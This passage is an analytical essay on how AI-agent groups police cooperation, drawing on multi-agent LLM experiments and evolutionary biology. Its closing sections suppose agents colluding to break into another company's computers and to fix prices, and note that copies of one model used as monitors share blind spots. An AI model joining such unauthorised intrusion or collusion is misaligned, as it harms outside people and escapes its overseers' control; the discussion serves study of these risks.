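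Stricter punishment seems to have increased cooperation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025). When the researchers let the agents set the size of the penalties, defectors took over by the second iteration. When they fixed penalties at three or six times what the punisher lost by punishing, the agents shifted to cooperative strategies. This is evidence against the idea that selection penalises strictness, at least in that range, although a strategy can spread without making its group richer. The experiment builds on a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which members punish both offenders and those who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson showed that such punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that doesn't benefit the group.

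### Who writes the rules

Groups of agents that make their own rules tend to make lenient ones. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed among themselves with rules that an outside optimiser evolved for them. In one public goods run, the optimiser produced an instruction to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. A group that deliberated settled on a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth. Its members described this rule as enforced automatically, but nothing in the simulation enforced it. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt such rules, because it argues that an autonomous agent may not notice a demand that others impose on it, or may have no reason to comply.

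Leniency towards members can be disastrous for the group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and write its laws as short programs. A law takes effect if the group votes for it, and it can fine agents for excessive catches, transfer resources or remove a member. Self-government helped the group survive when fish were abundant. When the fishery couldn't support all five, the agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted them down.

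The contrast between optimiser and voters resembles that between selection on families and selection within them in Brandvain and Wade's model. An outside optimiser considers only the benefit to the group, while each voter must also consider that it may be penalised itself. Members may therefore prefer policing that looks too lax from outside, and their preference is weak evidence of which level is best for the whole.

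None of these experiments settles whether selection acts against strict policing. A test would need to compare groups that differ only in how strictly they police, from not at all to very strictly, and measure their total earnings after enforcement costs. Researchers could build this test from existing designs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) has separate settings for how readily agents monitor and punish, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) can vary how visible punishments are.

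### Punishment that grows with each offence

Many human communities that successfully manage a shared resource punish a first offence lightly and later ones more severely. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies these graduated sanctions to AI agents in firms, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, it goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting saves an agent one year, whatever the other does.

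Harré adds a penalty of λk years whenever an agent defects, where λ is the severity of the rule and k is the number of times the agent has already defected. Once λk exceeds the one year that defecting saves, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. With λ = 0.4, an agent's first three defections carry penalties of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 years, so all three are worthwhile. The fourth would carry a penalty of 1.2 years, so the agent stops defecting.

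The next table compares three levels of severity. The middle columns are for a partner that always cooperates. The last column is for an agent that intends to cooperate but defects ten times by accident, with a count of defections that never goes down.

| Severity λ | Defections that pay | Years the defector saves | Extra years for the pair | Penalties for ten accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
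| 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 27 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 |

A stricter rule limits deliberate defection sooner but punishes accidents far more. The best severity therefore depends on how often agents make mistakes, as it does for honeybee workers that sometimes mistakenly destroy the queen's eggs. Harré suggests giving old offences less weight over time, which would protect an agent that makes occasional mistakes but would also let a calculating agent defect again each time its past offences had lost enough weight.

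Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even lightly punished offences, because these increase later penalties. The rule as stated doesn't imply this. An agent is penalised only when it defects, so it can defect for as long as the gain exceeds the penalty, then cooperate for the rest of the game without further penalties. To deter the first defection, the rule would have to punish it too, or the partner would have to retaliate.

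Harré also links the argument to selection, which the example doesn't do. Each firm operates under a set of rules, which spreads among firms if its benefits minus its costs are above average. The costs include monitoring, enforcing penalties and updating the rules. Selection among firms would then favour an intermediate level of policing, for the same reason as in a body or a beehive. This is a theoretical model, however, and Harré doesn't measure the costs.

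Harré's rule also assumes that defection does harm. In the threshold game, however, a penalty heavy enough to stop all free-riding would leave the group's total a fifth below its maximum.

### Copies of one model

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, which invites a comparison with close kin or even clones. The comparison works well for copies that train together on a shared reward, because they share one set of weights and no copy can pass on a change that benefits it at the others' expense. It works less well after deployment, when copies serve different users with different instructions. When Willis and colleagues filled groups entirely with GPT's Selfish strategies for the public goods game, the programs didn't cooperate and the groups achieved almost the lowest possible welfare, even though all the programs came from the same model.

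Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy that polices other copies may miss their errors. If an agent misses 10% of the faults in its own work, and an independent checker misses 10% of those, 1% of the faults get through. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spots, it misses every fault that the agent missed, and 10% get through.

Shared errors also affect how much a group gains by tolerating dissent. The experiments on punishment penalise agents for what they contribute, not for disagreeing, so they don't measure how much a group loses by enforcing agreement. Suppose, for example, that five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If a rule makes them all adopt the first agent's answer, the group is right only 70% of the time. If the five are copies that always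 make the same mistakes, the rule changes nothing, because they never disagree. If all five share half of their mistakes and make the rest independently, the vote is right 81% of the time, so dissent is worth keeping even when the agents are only partly independent.

Another difference that favours policing in AI groups is that developers can install safeguards before any agent misbehaves. A suppressor gene can't spread until the distorter has begun to do harm, and the wait may be very long. Developers can also read strategies written as programs, like those in the study by Willis and colleagues, and reject dangerous ones. But selection hasn't adjusted these safeguards to the harm they prevent. Developers decide how strict to make them based on the harm they expect, and those who overestimate a danger can keep a needlessly strict rule for as long as they can sustain it.

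### The group's function and people's interests

The argument so far defines harm by its effect on the group, but a group of AI agents can function well and still harm people outside it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two suspects who "cooperate" by staying silent serve less time, and a rule that punishes confession helps them at the expense of everyone who wants the crime solved. Similarly, agents that set prices for competing shops might learn to keep prices high. Policing any agent that undercut the others would then benefit the sellers and harm their customers.

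Suppose that 1,000 agents share a task, and 600 of them work together to break into another company's computers because that would raise the group's score. Less conflict among the agents would not make them safer, and better internal policing might lead some of the other 400 to join the break-in.

An agent that refuses to join such a project, or reports it to people, is in conflict with its group and may lower the group's score. Training on a shared reward could remove that refusal, and so could keeping only the highest-scoring teams. But if developers subtract points for unauthorised actions, or drop any configuration that takes them, selection on the group favours refusal. In nature, harm to a whole is measured by the effect on its descendants, and no one can change that standard, whereas the people who set the reward for a group of AI agents choose the standard themselves. The policing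 that evolves under that reward will protect people only as far as the reward takes their interests into account.
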